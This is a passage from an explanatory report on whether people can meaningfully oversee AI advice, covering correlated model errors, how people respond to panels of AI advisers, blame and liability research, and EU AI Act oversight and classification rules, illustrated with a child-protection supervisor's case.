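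The choice of model also matters. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.12 between the error patterns of Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, but about 0.90 among a group of other leading models. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to predict which models will fail together. They compressed ordinary written responses from 38 models to measure how much structure each pair shared. On ten unrelated tests, the pairs with the least shared structure had about half as many shared errors beyond chance as the pairs with the most. Tieman and Markou did not test whether consulting a dissimilar pair leads to better decisions, and an office can't assume that models from two companies give independent advice.

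### How independent are people?

The case for a human adviser is stronger if people's errors overlap less than AI models' do. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models from different companies to estimate the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro cites earlier research in which the usual figure for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

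That comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Spiro measures an error as the gap between the forecast and what happened. If two sensible forecasters both give an event a 60 percent chance and it doesn't happen, both are 60 points off, even if neither copied the other or was biased. A fair comparison would need a human figure based on the same questions and the same measure.

Spiro also checked whether forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus moved towards the models' views after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. They did, but only about as much as one would expect if they were just learning more about the events. The study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and these forecasters were much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy the models. The result is therefore almost no evidence about whether a tired call screener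 with forty pages to read would rely on AI.

Even a colleague who has never used a chatbot may share some of its mistakes, since language models learn from what people write. Before ChatGPT was released, the Metaculus forecasters' errors followed much the same pattern across subjects as the models', though with only five subjects this could be a coincidence.

### Advice from several AIs at once

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested how people use advice from a panel of AIs in *More Isn't Always Better*. In the main experiment, 260 Japanese crowd workers each made 50 predictions on one of three subjects: whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to see a partner again. For each one, they answered, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and answered again. Every AI was right on 35 of the 50 cases.

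Average accuracy on income was 73.7 percent with three AIs and 70.6 percent with one. On dating, median accuracy rose from about 64 to 68 percent. The number of AIs made no significant difference on reoffending, and five AIs were not significantly better than one on any subject.

Agreement within the panel had a much larger effect on what people did. The table covers cases from the three-AI groups where a participant's first answer differed from the panel's majority.

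| Task | Switched when the majority was right: unanimous / split | Kept own answer when the majority was wrong: unanimous / split |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% / 46% | 21% / 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% / 31% | 42% / 75% |
| Dating | 59% / 37% | 32% / 65% |

People who had the right answer about someone's income changed it four times in five when all three AIs disagreed with them. In the groups with five AIs, participants who disagreed with all five about reoffending switched 67 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent when one of the five gave a different answer from the rest. A three-to-two split mostly seemed to confuse people and did not improve their accuracy.

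It makes some sense to trust a unanimous panel more than a divided one, because it is more likely to be right. Tsuchiya and Baba think participants were partly adding up the evidence and partly conforming. Some participants wrote that the majority seemed more likely to be correct, and one wrote, "Repeated similar opinions felt pressuring."

The advisers were simple statistical models called decision trees, with explanations written by GPT-4o, so the experiment did not test how people respond to several current language models. Participants could compare the AIs' reasoning, because each answer came with an explanation and they had to pick out the features listed in it. They still abandoned many right answers when the panel was unanimous. If a supervisor responds to agreement the same way, and the AIs' errors overlap as much as Hossain and colleagues found, she will probably follow a unanimous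 panel too readily.

In a second experiment, another 88 people saw panels of three AIs with human faces, names and a conversational tone. Their accuracy and reliance did not differ significantly from those of people who saw the plain version. But they knew that the advisers were AIs, unlike the officers who read the report on the ship.

### Labels, sources and first opinions

One remedy is to require advisers to say when they have used AI. If the intelligence report had carried such a label, the officers would have known from the start what they learned only after aircraft were in the air.

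One objection is that an AI label may lead people to discount good advice. The experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues gives this some support. People heeded identical advice about sarcasm less often when they thought it came from an AI, but on the other three tasks the AI label made them heed it more.

Discounting a copied opinion can also be a mistake. If the colleague copies an AI that is right 80 percent of the time, his advice is right 80 percent of the time too. The supervisor should not ignore it if she has no other adviser, though she should give it no extra weight if she has already taken that AI's answer into account.

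A label that says only "AI-assisted" doesn't show the decision maker whether an adviser got his opinion from AI. It would cover a colleague who used a chatbot to translate a caller's voicemail and one who asked it whether to investigate, though only the second got his opinion from it. If the label makes advisers less credible, some will also stop admitting that they used AI. These are good reasons for the label to state which system the adviser used and for what, but weaker reasons to have no label at all, at least when a wrong decision could start a war.

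Another remedy is to record where each claim came from. The colleague might write "teacher, by phone, Tuesday" beside one fact and "county records" beside another. These notes would also show when two people had relied on the same faulty file, which no AI label can do. Recording sources answers Schneider's complaint about bad officers with or without AI, and may well be the most useful of these remedies.

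Asking advisers for their sources works only if somebody checks them. Manrique and colleagues found that only about half of the legal rules AI models cited were correct. The rest were the wrong rule or did not exist. The models had no internet access, so tools that can look things up may do better. Still, a chatbot can produce a convincing list of sources as easily as a convincing report. US officials told CNN that no single set of rules governs how the military must verify AI-generated information before acting on it.

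The office can also ask the colleague for his opinion before he sees the score. He may be less accurate without it, but his agreement with the AI can still be stronger evidence that the answer is right. If he copies the AI half the time, an answer they share is right 86 percent of the time. That rises to 90 percent if he works alone, even if he is right in only 70 percent of cases. His independent agreement would be weaker evidence than the half-copied opinion only if his own accuracy fell below 60 percent.

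The adviser can still look at the county's score after giving his first opinion and change his mind, provided the record includes both answers. But hiding the score until then does not stop him from asking a chatbot on his phone. If that chatbot makes many of the same mistakes as the county's tool, his first opinion will be less independent than it looks.

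## Who answers for the outcome when AI advice is followed or ignored?

If the supervisor closes the boy's case and he comes to harm, someone will ask why she set aside a score of 17. If she investigates because of the score and the family turns out to need only groceries, she may have to explain that too. Many people would hold her responsible whatever the score, because she made the decision. Oleksandr Balanutsa, Ukraine's ambassador to the United Arab Emirates, applied this view to war in Khaleej Times' *'People make the call'* (2026). He said that if a system recommends a wrong decision, "the responsibility lies with the person who presses the button."

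### The case for holding the decision maker accountable

This view has three premises. The supervisor has authority, because no investigator visits the family unless she orders it. She has the knowledge she needs or can get it, because she can read the file and ask the colleague who took the call. And she could have decided otherwise. If all three are true, she can't excuse a bad decision by blaming the advice, just as a driver who goes the wrong way down a one-way street can't excuse himself by blaming his passenger.

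Authority is usually the easiest premise to establish, because the office's rules name the person who decides. It is less certain that this person knew enough to question the advice. In the Allegheny case where a jailed father's records inflated a score, a supervisor who had never heard of the father would have had no reason to doubt the score.

A person can also have the power to refuse but too little time to use it well. Saif Al Dhaheri, an Emirati official on the same panel as Balanutsa, said that response teams often had just 90 seconds to act on missile and drone threats. Someone could refuse to press a button in that time, but may not be able to find out whether refusing is right.

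These doubts weaken the case for blaming the supervisor more than the case for making her explain. If she tells an inquiry that she had two minutes to decide and was given a number without reasons, she has accounted for her decision and given the inquiry good reason to question the manager who set the timetable. She can therefore have a duty to explain even if one of the premises is false, provided the inquiry is willing to pursue the matter with someone else. Punishing her is much harder to justify unless all three premises are true.

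A defender of the button view might reply that she should have asked for more time. That is fair if the office would have granted it, but much less fair if every supervisor has the same two minutes and those who complain lose their jobs.

### Crumple zones and responsibility gaps

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in a 2019 paper that people often blame human operators for failures they could barely control. She calls this a "moral crumple zone" because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a control-room light led operators to think that a valve had closed when it was still open. Much of the public blame fell on the operators. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in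 *AI and Human Oversight*, cite a similar warning that doctors, and even patients, could become scapegoats for the failures of opaque AI systems.

However, an AI adviser leaves its user more control than a reactor or an autopilot does, because nothing happens until she acts. Elish's argument applies well to a supervisor who had two minutes and an unexplained number, but hardly to one who had a free afternoon, the whole file and a colleague who knew the family. If nobody could blame the second supervisor either, she would have less reason to read the file. The crumple zone is a good reason to examine a person's working conditions before blaming her, but not to excuse everyone who worked with a machine.

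Some philosophers worry instead that nobody deserves the blame. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", because their makers cannot predict what they will do and it seems unfair to hold people responsible for what they could neither predict nor control. Suppose a child with a score of 3 comes to harm. The supervisor could not see why the score was low, the developer could not have foreseen this family's case, and the county had bought a tool that passed its tests.

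Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, asks whether the clinician, the developer or the institution should answer when AI-assisted diagnosis harms a patient, and considers the question unresolved in law and philosophy. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a review, adds that if nobody can see how a system reached its output, it is hard to establish what caused the error and therefore who was negligent.

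The gap looks smaller when we consider what people could predict across many cases. A county that uses a tool with a known error rate of one in ten on 1,000 referrals a year can expect about 100 wrong recommendations. It can't know in advance which families will be affected, but it chose to accept those errors and decided how much time its staff would have to catch them. Legislators can also make someone pay for harm without proof of fault, as they have for many defective products. Compensation alone won't satisfy a parent who wants to know who did wrong, but the parent can reasonably look to the county's choices for an answer.

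### Green's critique of human oversight

In a 2022 article, Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee them. He concluded that "people are unable to perform the desired oversight functions" (quoted in Kandikatla and Radeljić). He also argues that these policies make bad algorithms easier to adopt. An agency can tell critics that a person will catch the errors, and when that person misses them, the public blames the person for a tool the agency should not have bought.

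Green would place the main burden on institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the task and that evidence supports the kind of oversight the agency proposes.

Green's claim about people's abilities is too strong as a general rule, since Allegheny's call screeners did notice many faulty scores. Institutions also can't do the supervisor's job for her, because a committee that approved the tool last year cannot know that an aunt has begun to bring the boy meals. But neither objection affects his main point, which is about the burden of proof. If the county claims that its supervisors will catch the tool's mistakes, it should have to test that claim rather than leave families to disprove it.

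### The approval button

This dispute came before members of the US Congress in September 2026, at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told them, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," according to Military Times. She said the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system's recommendation. She and Balanutsa both draw on the war in Ukraine, but he assigns responsibility based on who acted, while she considers what that person could have known and done.

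Other witnesses questioned what an inquiry could establish later. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that AI can speed up targeting so much that it is hard to tell whether anyone exercised real judgement before a strike. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, said that investigators may be unable to reconstruct how a complex system produced a recommendation. If they can't, an officer would find it hard to explain why he trusted it.

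The public may learn little about AI's role in a military strike. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab. It killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. US military investigators said American forces had probably carried out the strike. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI, including the Maven Smart System, had helped to identify the school as a target. The Pentagon has not released its findings, so the public doesn't know whether AI played any part. Klasing proposed that the Pentagon disclose in its annual reports on civilian casualties when AI played a part.

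Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace cautioned against treating AI as the source of every problem. If commanders decide beforehand how much civilian harm is acceptable, he said, the system operates within limits that people set. This places some responsibility on people well above the officer who presses the button. Both Balanutsa's view and discussions of a responsibility gap tend to leave those people out.

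Campaigners also want human approval to be more than a formality. In its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation asks Congress to require that a human operator approve each target, with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgement. In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), Human Rights Watch calls for the speed and scale of military AI systems to stay within their users' cognitive capacities. Under these proposals, a person would still answer for the decision, but her superiors would have to answer for whether she was able to make it properly.

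### How unequal blame changes a decision

The prospect of blame can also change the decision itself. On a yes-or-no question, let p be the chance that the AI is wrong, F the blame for a wrong decision that followed it, and G the blame for a wrong decision that ignored it. If the supervisor follows the AI, she errs only when it is wrong, so she can expect blame of p × F. If she decides against it, she errs only when it is right, so she can expect (1 − p) × G. Ignoring the AI is the safer course for her only if:

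p > G ÷ (F + G)

When blame is equal, the threshold is 50 percent, and the supervisor does best to ignore the AI whenever it is more likely wrong than right. When G is three times F, the threshold is 75 percent, so a supervisor who thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the AI is wrong would still protect herself by following it.

A colleague's objection would also need to be much stronger evidence to change her decision. If the AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, the colleague would have to be 27 times as likely to object when the AI is wrong as when it is right, instead of nine times.

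A threshold other than 50 percent can be justified, since some errors do more harm than others. If leaving a child in danger is four times as bad as a needless visit, the supervisor should reject advice to investigate only when the chance that it is wrong exceeds 80 percent, and reject advice to close when that chance exceeds 20 percent. She would have the same thresholds if her office blamed her in proportion to the harm.

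Now suppose that a score makes blame less proportionate. Closing a case despite a high score draws nine times the blame of a needless visit, because newspapers can print the score. If she follows a low score and a child comes to harm, she gets only twice the blame of a needless visit, because the score partly excuses her.

| AI's advice | Threshold for ignoring it if blame matches harm | Threshold if the score changes the blame |
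|---|---|---|
| Investigate | 4 ÷ (1 + 4) = 80% | 9 ÷ (1 + 9) = 90% |
| Close | 1 ÷ (4 + 1) = 20% | 1 ÷ (2 + 1) = 33% |

Blame now pushes her to follow the AI whether it recommends investigating a family or closing the case, so she investigates some families she should leave alone and closes some cases she should investigate. The formula assumes that she cares only about blame and that every mistake is discovered. If only some mistakes are discovered, F and G must each be multiplied by the chance of discovery. An office rarely learns that a visit was needless unless the family complains.

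Albright found that bail judges became more lenient when they received lenient recommendations, which suggests that protection from blame affects decisions in practice. On Albright's account, a judge who releases someone later arrested for a violent crime suffers less damage to her reputation if an official recommendation supported the release. In the formula, the recommendation lowers F.

Albright inferred this motive from the judges' decisions, but some judges may instead have taken the recommendation as a sign of what the state wanted. Cover from blame is also not always harmful. If fear of bad publicity had been making judges too harsh, a recommendation that reduced that fear could have improved their decisions.

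### What mock jurors blame doctors for

Most experiments on whether people blame decision makers more for ignoring an AI concern doctors. Some legal scholars had expected that doctors would instead risk liability by following an AI that recommended anything unusual, because courts favour standard care.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested how people judge a doctor who accepts or rejects AI advice. They recruited a nationally representative sample of about 2,000 American adults, of whom 1,356 passed comprehension checks. Participants read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or an unusual one, 4,500 mg. The doctor either accepted the advice or rejected it and gave the other dose. The treatment harmed the patient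 in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, so a higher rating means a lower risk of liability.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). They added German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts the courts appoint, and added German laypeople for comparison.

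| Participants | Standard dose advised: accepted / rejected | Unusual dose advised: accepted / rejected |
|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 (1,356) | 5.77 / 3.87 | 5.09 / 4.55 |
| US adults, 2023 (1,202) | 5.45 / 4.74 | 5.16 / 5.03 |
| German doctors (248) | 6.03 / 5.31 | 6.07 / 5.79 |
| German laypeople (1,358) | 5.24 / 4.73 | 4.80 / 4.94 |

(The paper prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

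Every group gave its lowest rating to the doctor who rejected standard advice. But that doctor also gave the patient five times the normal dose, so the rating reflects both the dose and the rejection of the advice. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose is fairer. In 2020, participants rated a doctor who gave the standard dose 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if it had not, a difference of 1.22 points. The difference was also 1.22 for doctors who gave the unusual dose. Participants thought the same treatment, with the same harm, was more reasonable when the AI had recommended it.

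Tacconelli and colleagues correctly emphasise that the American pattern persisted, but it also weakened. By 2023, both differences had shrunk to 0.42 points. Americans may have become less impressed by AI, or the two samples may have differed, since the later study excluded nearly half of its American participants.

These ratings give a rough blame threshold if we count the distance below 7 as blame. In 2020, American doctors could have expected less blame for ignoring standard advice than for following it only if the chance that it was wrong exceeded 72 percent. In 2023 the threshold was 59 percent. For advice to give an unusual dose, it was 56 percent in 2020 and 52 percent in 2023, so the participants left doctors almost free to use their own judgement.

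Real trials could go differently. Participants judged one written case without the lawyers, expert witnesses and fellow jurors who might change a real juror's mind. The hospital in the story used the AI routinely, so the results don't show how jurors would judge a doctor who consulted a chatbot on her own initiative.

Radiologists face a simpler version of the problem when they miss something that an AI found. In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist who missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer, according to *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a post on AZmed's company blog. Each story had five versions, which varied whether the radiologist had used an AI and whether it agreed with him. AZmed reports that 72.9 percent of participants judged against the radiologist when the AI had flagged the abnormality.

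Bernstein says in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that missing something an AI correctly finds could be worse for radiologists than missing it without AI. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants judged radiologists less severely when they learned the AI's error rates. That is sensible, because if half of an AI's alarms are false, a radiologist who dismisses one may have made a reasonable judgement, but a juror who knows only that the AI was right this time can't know that.

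Bernstein and colleagues then tested whether it mattered how many times the radiologist read the scan, using what Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes as the same hypothetical case. Nearly 75 percent of participants found that he had failed in his duty of care if he had read the scan once, compared with 53 percent if he had read it twice, although he reached the same wrong conclusion either way. Participants probably took the second reading as a sign of care. A hospital could exploit this by making its doctors record a second reading that adds nothing. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether a second reading would also reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality.

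Doctors see risks in both following AI advice and ignoring it. In the interviews for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, one psychiatrist said that if a doctor trusts the machine and the patient dies by suicide, "it's still the psychiatrist's fault." Others worried about their legal position when their assessment contradicted an AI recommendation. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports that most legal experts hold the professional responsible for the final decision, but that doctors could become liable for ignoring AI if its use becomes part of standard care. That liability would raise G, so doctors would need stronger evidence before they could safely reject bad advice.

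### Does accountability make people check?

An office might try to make its staff check the AI by holding them accountable. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in a version of their flight simulation published in 2000, holding some students accountable for different aspects of their performance. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. Holding students accountable for their response times or for keeping a symbol on its target did not reduce the bias.

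A 1998 study of pilots by the same researchers and a colleague was less encouraging. Telling pilots they were accountable made no significant difference to their errors. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation did check it more and make fewer errors. But the researchers found this only in a later analysis, and cautious pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

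In a 1999 review of the wider research, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability encourages careful thought only under particular conditions. Before they make up their minds, people must know that they will be questioned about how they decided rather than how things turned out. They must also not know which answer their audience prefers, because people who know this tend to give that answer.

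Some of the call screeners in Allegheny County seem to have done what they thought their audience wanted. They sided with the tool against their own judgement, believing that an analytics team tracked their overrides. The elected judges who followed more recommendations to detain when competitive elections were approaching may also have known what their audience wanted. Both groups felt accountable and followed the algorithm more.

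Outcomes alone are a poor basis for holding a supervisor accountable. Suppose supervisors each close 100 cases with equal care, and the child in each case has a 2 percent chance of serious harm. By luck alone, about 13 percent of the supervisors would have no cases of serious harm, and about 14 percent would have four or more. A manager who judged them by results would praise some and discipline others for the same quality of work.

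She should instead have to explain what she read, whom she asked, and why the score deserved the weight she gave it. She should also have to do this in some of the cases where she follows the AI. If the office questions only her overrides, it discourages her from disagreeing and gives her no reason to check the advice she accepts.

### Advisers who can answer for their advice

A human adviser can answer for his part in a decision in ways that an AI adviser can't. The supervisor can ask her colleague how he knows about the aunt's meals and how sure he is. If the boy comes to harm, an inquiry can ask the colleague the same questions. He may also have professional duties and a licence to lose, which gives him a reason to be careful and to admit when he doesn't know.

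The colleague can also share the blame, which lowers the supervisor's threshold for ignoring the AI. Suppose G is three times F, so that she is safer ignoring the AI only when the chance that it is wrong exceeds 75 percent. If the colleague supports her and takes half of the blame for a wrong override, G falls to 1.5 times F and her threshold falls to 60 percent. His support is useful if he knows something that the AI doesn't. Otherwise it is only an excuse, which protects her just as well but makes a bad override more likely.

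People also assign responsibility to software. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision* (Liu and Li, 2026) reports a vignette experiment in which 300 adults judged a legal decision that had gone wrong. When the AI had only searched documents, they rated the human reviewer's responsibility at 5.56 out of 7 and the AI's at 1.99. When the AI had made a recommendation that the reviewer could reject, the ratings were 4.44 for the reviewer and 3.22 for the AI. When it had done most of the analysis, they were 3.87 and 4.76.

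The exact figures deserve little weight because the stories differed in several ways at once, the participants were all 35 or younger, and the records of how the researchers recruited them are incomplete. But if observers do shift blame to an AI, which cannot pay compensation or lose a job, the shift has no practical effect unless somebody then holds the developer or the organisation that chose the system responsible.

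The developer and the county managers who bought the tool are further from the decision than a colleague is. The developer has never heard of the boy, and the managers may have since left. Calling a system advisory can distance them further. *Ethical and practical challenges of generative AI in healthcare and proposed solutions* cites the view of Abràmoff and colleagues that a developer should be at fault only if the clinician used the software properly, and that the clinician is at fault if she used it only for assistance. On that view, a developer could reduce its liability by giving users the option to disregard the software's advice, even if they seldom have time to do so.

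Radiologists disagree about who should answer for a bad outcome involving AI. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which 41 percent of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility, and another 41 percent favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

The case for sharing responsibility seems stronger, because each party controls something different. The developer can test the tool and disclose where it fails. The county chooses the tool, sets the caseload and decides how much to tell its staff about the model. The supervisor controls only what she does with the time and information she gets. If the developer hid a known fault, or the county gave her two minutes to read forty pages, her right to reject the tool's advice is a weak reason to excuse them.

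### What the affected person can contest

Debates about human oversight usually focus on the professional who uses the system. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) argues that the ability of the person subject to the decision to understand, question and reshape it is just as important. In the boy's case, that person is mainly his mother. If the supervisor tells her that she sent an investigator because the boy came to school hungry three days in a row, his mother can explain about the lost job and the aunt's meals. She has no such concern to respond to if the supervisor says only that the score was 17, and if nobody tells her about the score, she won't know there is anything to contest.

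She might correct a record that belongs to another family, or argue that the supervisor misread an accurate one. She would find it much harder to show that the model gives poverty too much weight, because one family cannot see how it scores other families. Showing that usually takes an auditor, a journalist or a court with access to many cases.

Computer scientists have tried to help affected people by explaining what would have to change for a system to give a different result. Ji describes a later refinement, "actionable recourse", which limits the explanation to things the person can change. This helps a loan applicant who can pay off a credit card and apply again, but it does little for a mother whose score is high because of five earlier referrals, which she can't undo. She needs someone to reconsider the decision about her family.

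A decision maker's freedom to ignore a score can make the score harder to contest. In *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin case, Eric Loomis challenged his prison sentence because the judge had seen a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial tool whose formula was a trade secret. The state's Supreme Court rejected the challenge. It held that judges could consider such scores, with written warnings about their limits, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. The judge's discretion, which should have protected Loomis from a bad score, was part of the reason he could not examine how the company had weighted the answers that went into it, though he could check the answers themselves.

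The boy has even less chance to object. If the supervisor wrongly closes his case, nobody will notify him, and he may never learn that she considered it. He depends on his teacher to call again.

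## What do laws, agencies and AI developers require of a system that only advises?

In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin court accepted a score with a secret formula partly because the judge was free to disregard it. Legislators and regulators rely on the same freedom in two ways. Some require whoever builds or uses an AI adviser to make sure that people can disregard its output. Others exempt systems that only advise from some or all of the rules.

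These two uses can conflict. If the supervisor's right to reject the score of 17 exempted the county's tool from the law, nobody would be legally required to give her the time or information she needs to reject it sensibly.

### The duty to let people disregard the output

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets out detailed requirements for human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes many tools for hiring, lending and public benefits. The provider, meaning the company that supplies the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended in July 2026.

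Paragraph 4 lists what those people must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output.

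Those last four powers apply at different moments. In the boy's case, the supervisor would not be using the tool if she decided before opening the score. She would disregard it if she saw the score of 17 and gave it no weight, and override it if the form recommended an investigation and she closed the case. If the software had already sent an investigator, she would reverse its output by calling him back. A county that requires her to open the score before every decision takes away her power not to use the tool, even if it leaves her the other three.

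The Act mentions automation bias particularly for systems that give information or recommendations, so its drafters saw that advice could do harm. But on automation bias it requires only that people be aware of it. Judging by Skitka's experiment, a training session could meet that requirement and leave the supervisor just as likely to close a dangerous case because it scored 3.

Paragraph 4 also sets no minimum time per case and does not forbid managers from counting overrides. A regulator could still argue that nobody can oversee a tool "effectively" with two minutes for a forty-page file. Article 26 supports that argument by requiring the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

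Article 14 requires a second human opinion only for remote biometric identification, in which software matches a person to a database, for example by face or gait. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A child-protection supervisor could decide alone without breaching the rule.

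Providers don't have to comply with Article 14 yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them, according to *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), a guide by the law firm Freshfields. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the same dates.

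### What makes oversight effective

In September 2025, staff of the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, published *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making*. It concentrates on the organisation around the reviewer, because even a good override button is of little use if a manager forbids staff to press it. It adopts the four conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues proposed, and states that it offers no legal interpretation or official policy position.

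The paper recommends that reviewers have stable jobs, enough time for the kind of judgement involved, and training that includes examples of the system's failures. They must also be able to override the system without fearing "implicit or explicit consequences". Poland's job centres lacked several of these conditions. From 2014 to 2019, their software sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers had the authority to change a category, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

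Targets can have the same effect as a ban. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, officials had to review automated demands that welfare recipients repay money. Many officials processed the demands without a proper review, because management cared more about how many were issued than about whether the demands were right.

Reviewers may also use their freedom in ways lawmakers did not intend. The *TechDispatch* describes a study by the EU's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions. Some saw recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others saw recommendations from one that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness. A right to override a biased system does little to correct the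 bias if the reviewer shares it or thinks her employer does.

The paper's most far-reaching proposal is that an organisation whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations should treat the system as if it operated autonomously. Audits of how often staff agree with a system could help identify such cases. One audit found that Spanish police followed VioGén, an algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence, 95 percent of the time. That rate is a good reason to look more closely, but it doesn't measure how much the algorithm influenced the police.

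### When is advice too minor to regulate?

The duty in Article 14 of the AI Act applies only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out an exception for a system on the Annex III list that poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". At first sight, this could cover any system whose output people may ignore.

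The exception covers only systems intended for one of four limited jobs: performing a narrow procedural task, improving the result of completed human work, detecting patterns or deviations in past decisions, or preparing for an assessment. A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it does one of these jobs. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or likely behaviour.

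The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, state that having a human decision maker is not enough to earn the exception. A system's classification depends on its intended purpose, which adding a person to the process does not change. Human involvement matters only as evidence that the system does one of the four limited jobs. By this standard, producing a score is more than a narrow procedural task, and making a specific recommendation is more than preparation because it "plays a decisive role" in the assessment or decision.

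The rule is too strong as a claim about behaviour, since the Utah judges who saw a risk tool's recommendations went against them about half the time. But it makes sense as a way to classify products, because a provider has to classify its system before anyone uses it, when it can't know whether a particular office will follow the advice.

In one of the Commission's examples, which resembles the supervisor's case, software assesses applications for healthcare to determine whether an outside body should examine them in depth. A case handler decides whether to forward each application, but the system is still high-risk because its assessment is a decisive step towards further examination. The Commission also treats a chatbot as high-risk if it gives a case handler legal answers tailored to one person's claim for care. A chatbot that only looks up facts, such as the applicant's age, can qualify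 for the exception.

The Commission is less convincing on summaries. Software that summarises medical reports for a case handler can qualify if the handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. But a summary can change a decision by leaving something out, and people are most likely to skip the originals when they are busy. If software condensed the boy's forty pages into one and dropped the note on page thirty, a supervisor with two minutes would probably never learn of it.

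Freedom to ignore advice matters more in the Commission's example of a food delivery app that tells couriers which areas are likely to be busy. The Commission places the app outside the high-risk category for managing workers because couriers are "free to ignore the suggestions". It adds that they face no penalty for doing so, that the company keeps no specific record of who accepted or rejected a suggestion, and that ignoring one does not reduce their access to future work. Some of Allegheny's call screeners, by contrast, worried about override counts. The comparison is limited, though, because the couriers are choosing where they themselves will work, while the supervisor is deciding about someone else's family.

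If the supervisor worked in Europe, the exception would not cover her tool, because it profiles people. But the tool might not be on the Annex III list at all. Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether someone is eligible for essential benefits and services, and an investigator's visit is not a benefit or service that a family applies for. Point 6(a) covers systems that assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime, which would include a child's risk of abuse, but only if the systems are for use by law enforcement authorities or on their behalf.

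A child-protection office is not a police force, but Freshfields notes that, under the draft, the system's task matters more than the formal status of the body using it. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the tool is covered. If it isn't, that would be because the list has a gap, not because the supervisor is free to ignore the score.

Providers also make the first judgement about whether their system qualifies for the exception. A provider that thinks it does must document its reasons and register the system, but doesn't need prior approval. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* provides a checklist for this judgement, which also covers whether transitional rules apply to systems already on the market. The guidelines won't be legally binding even once the Commission finishes them, but regulators will probably follow them.

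### When does a score count as the decision?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. It allows exceptions for some contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Read literally, the word "solely" would exclude every system that only advises.

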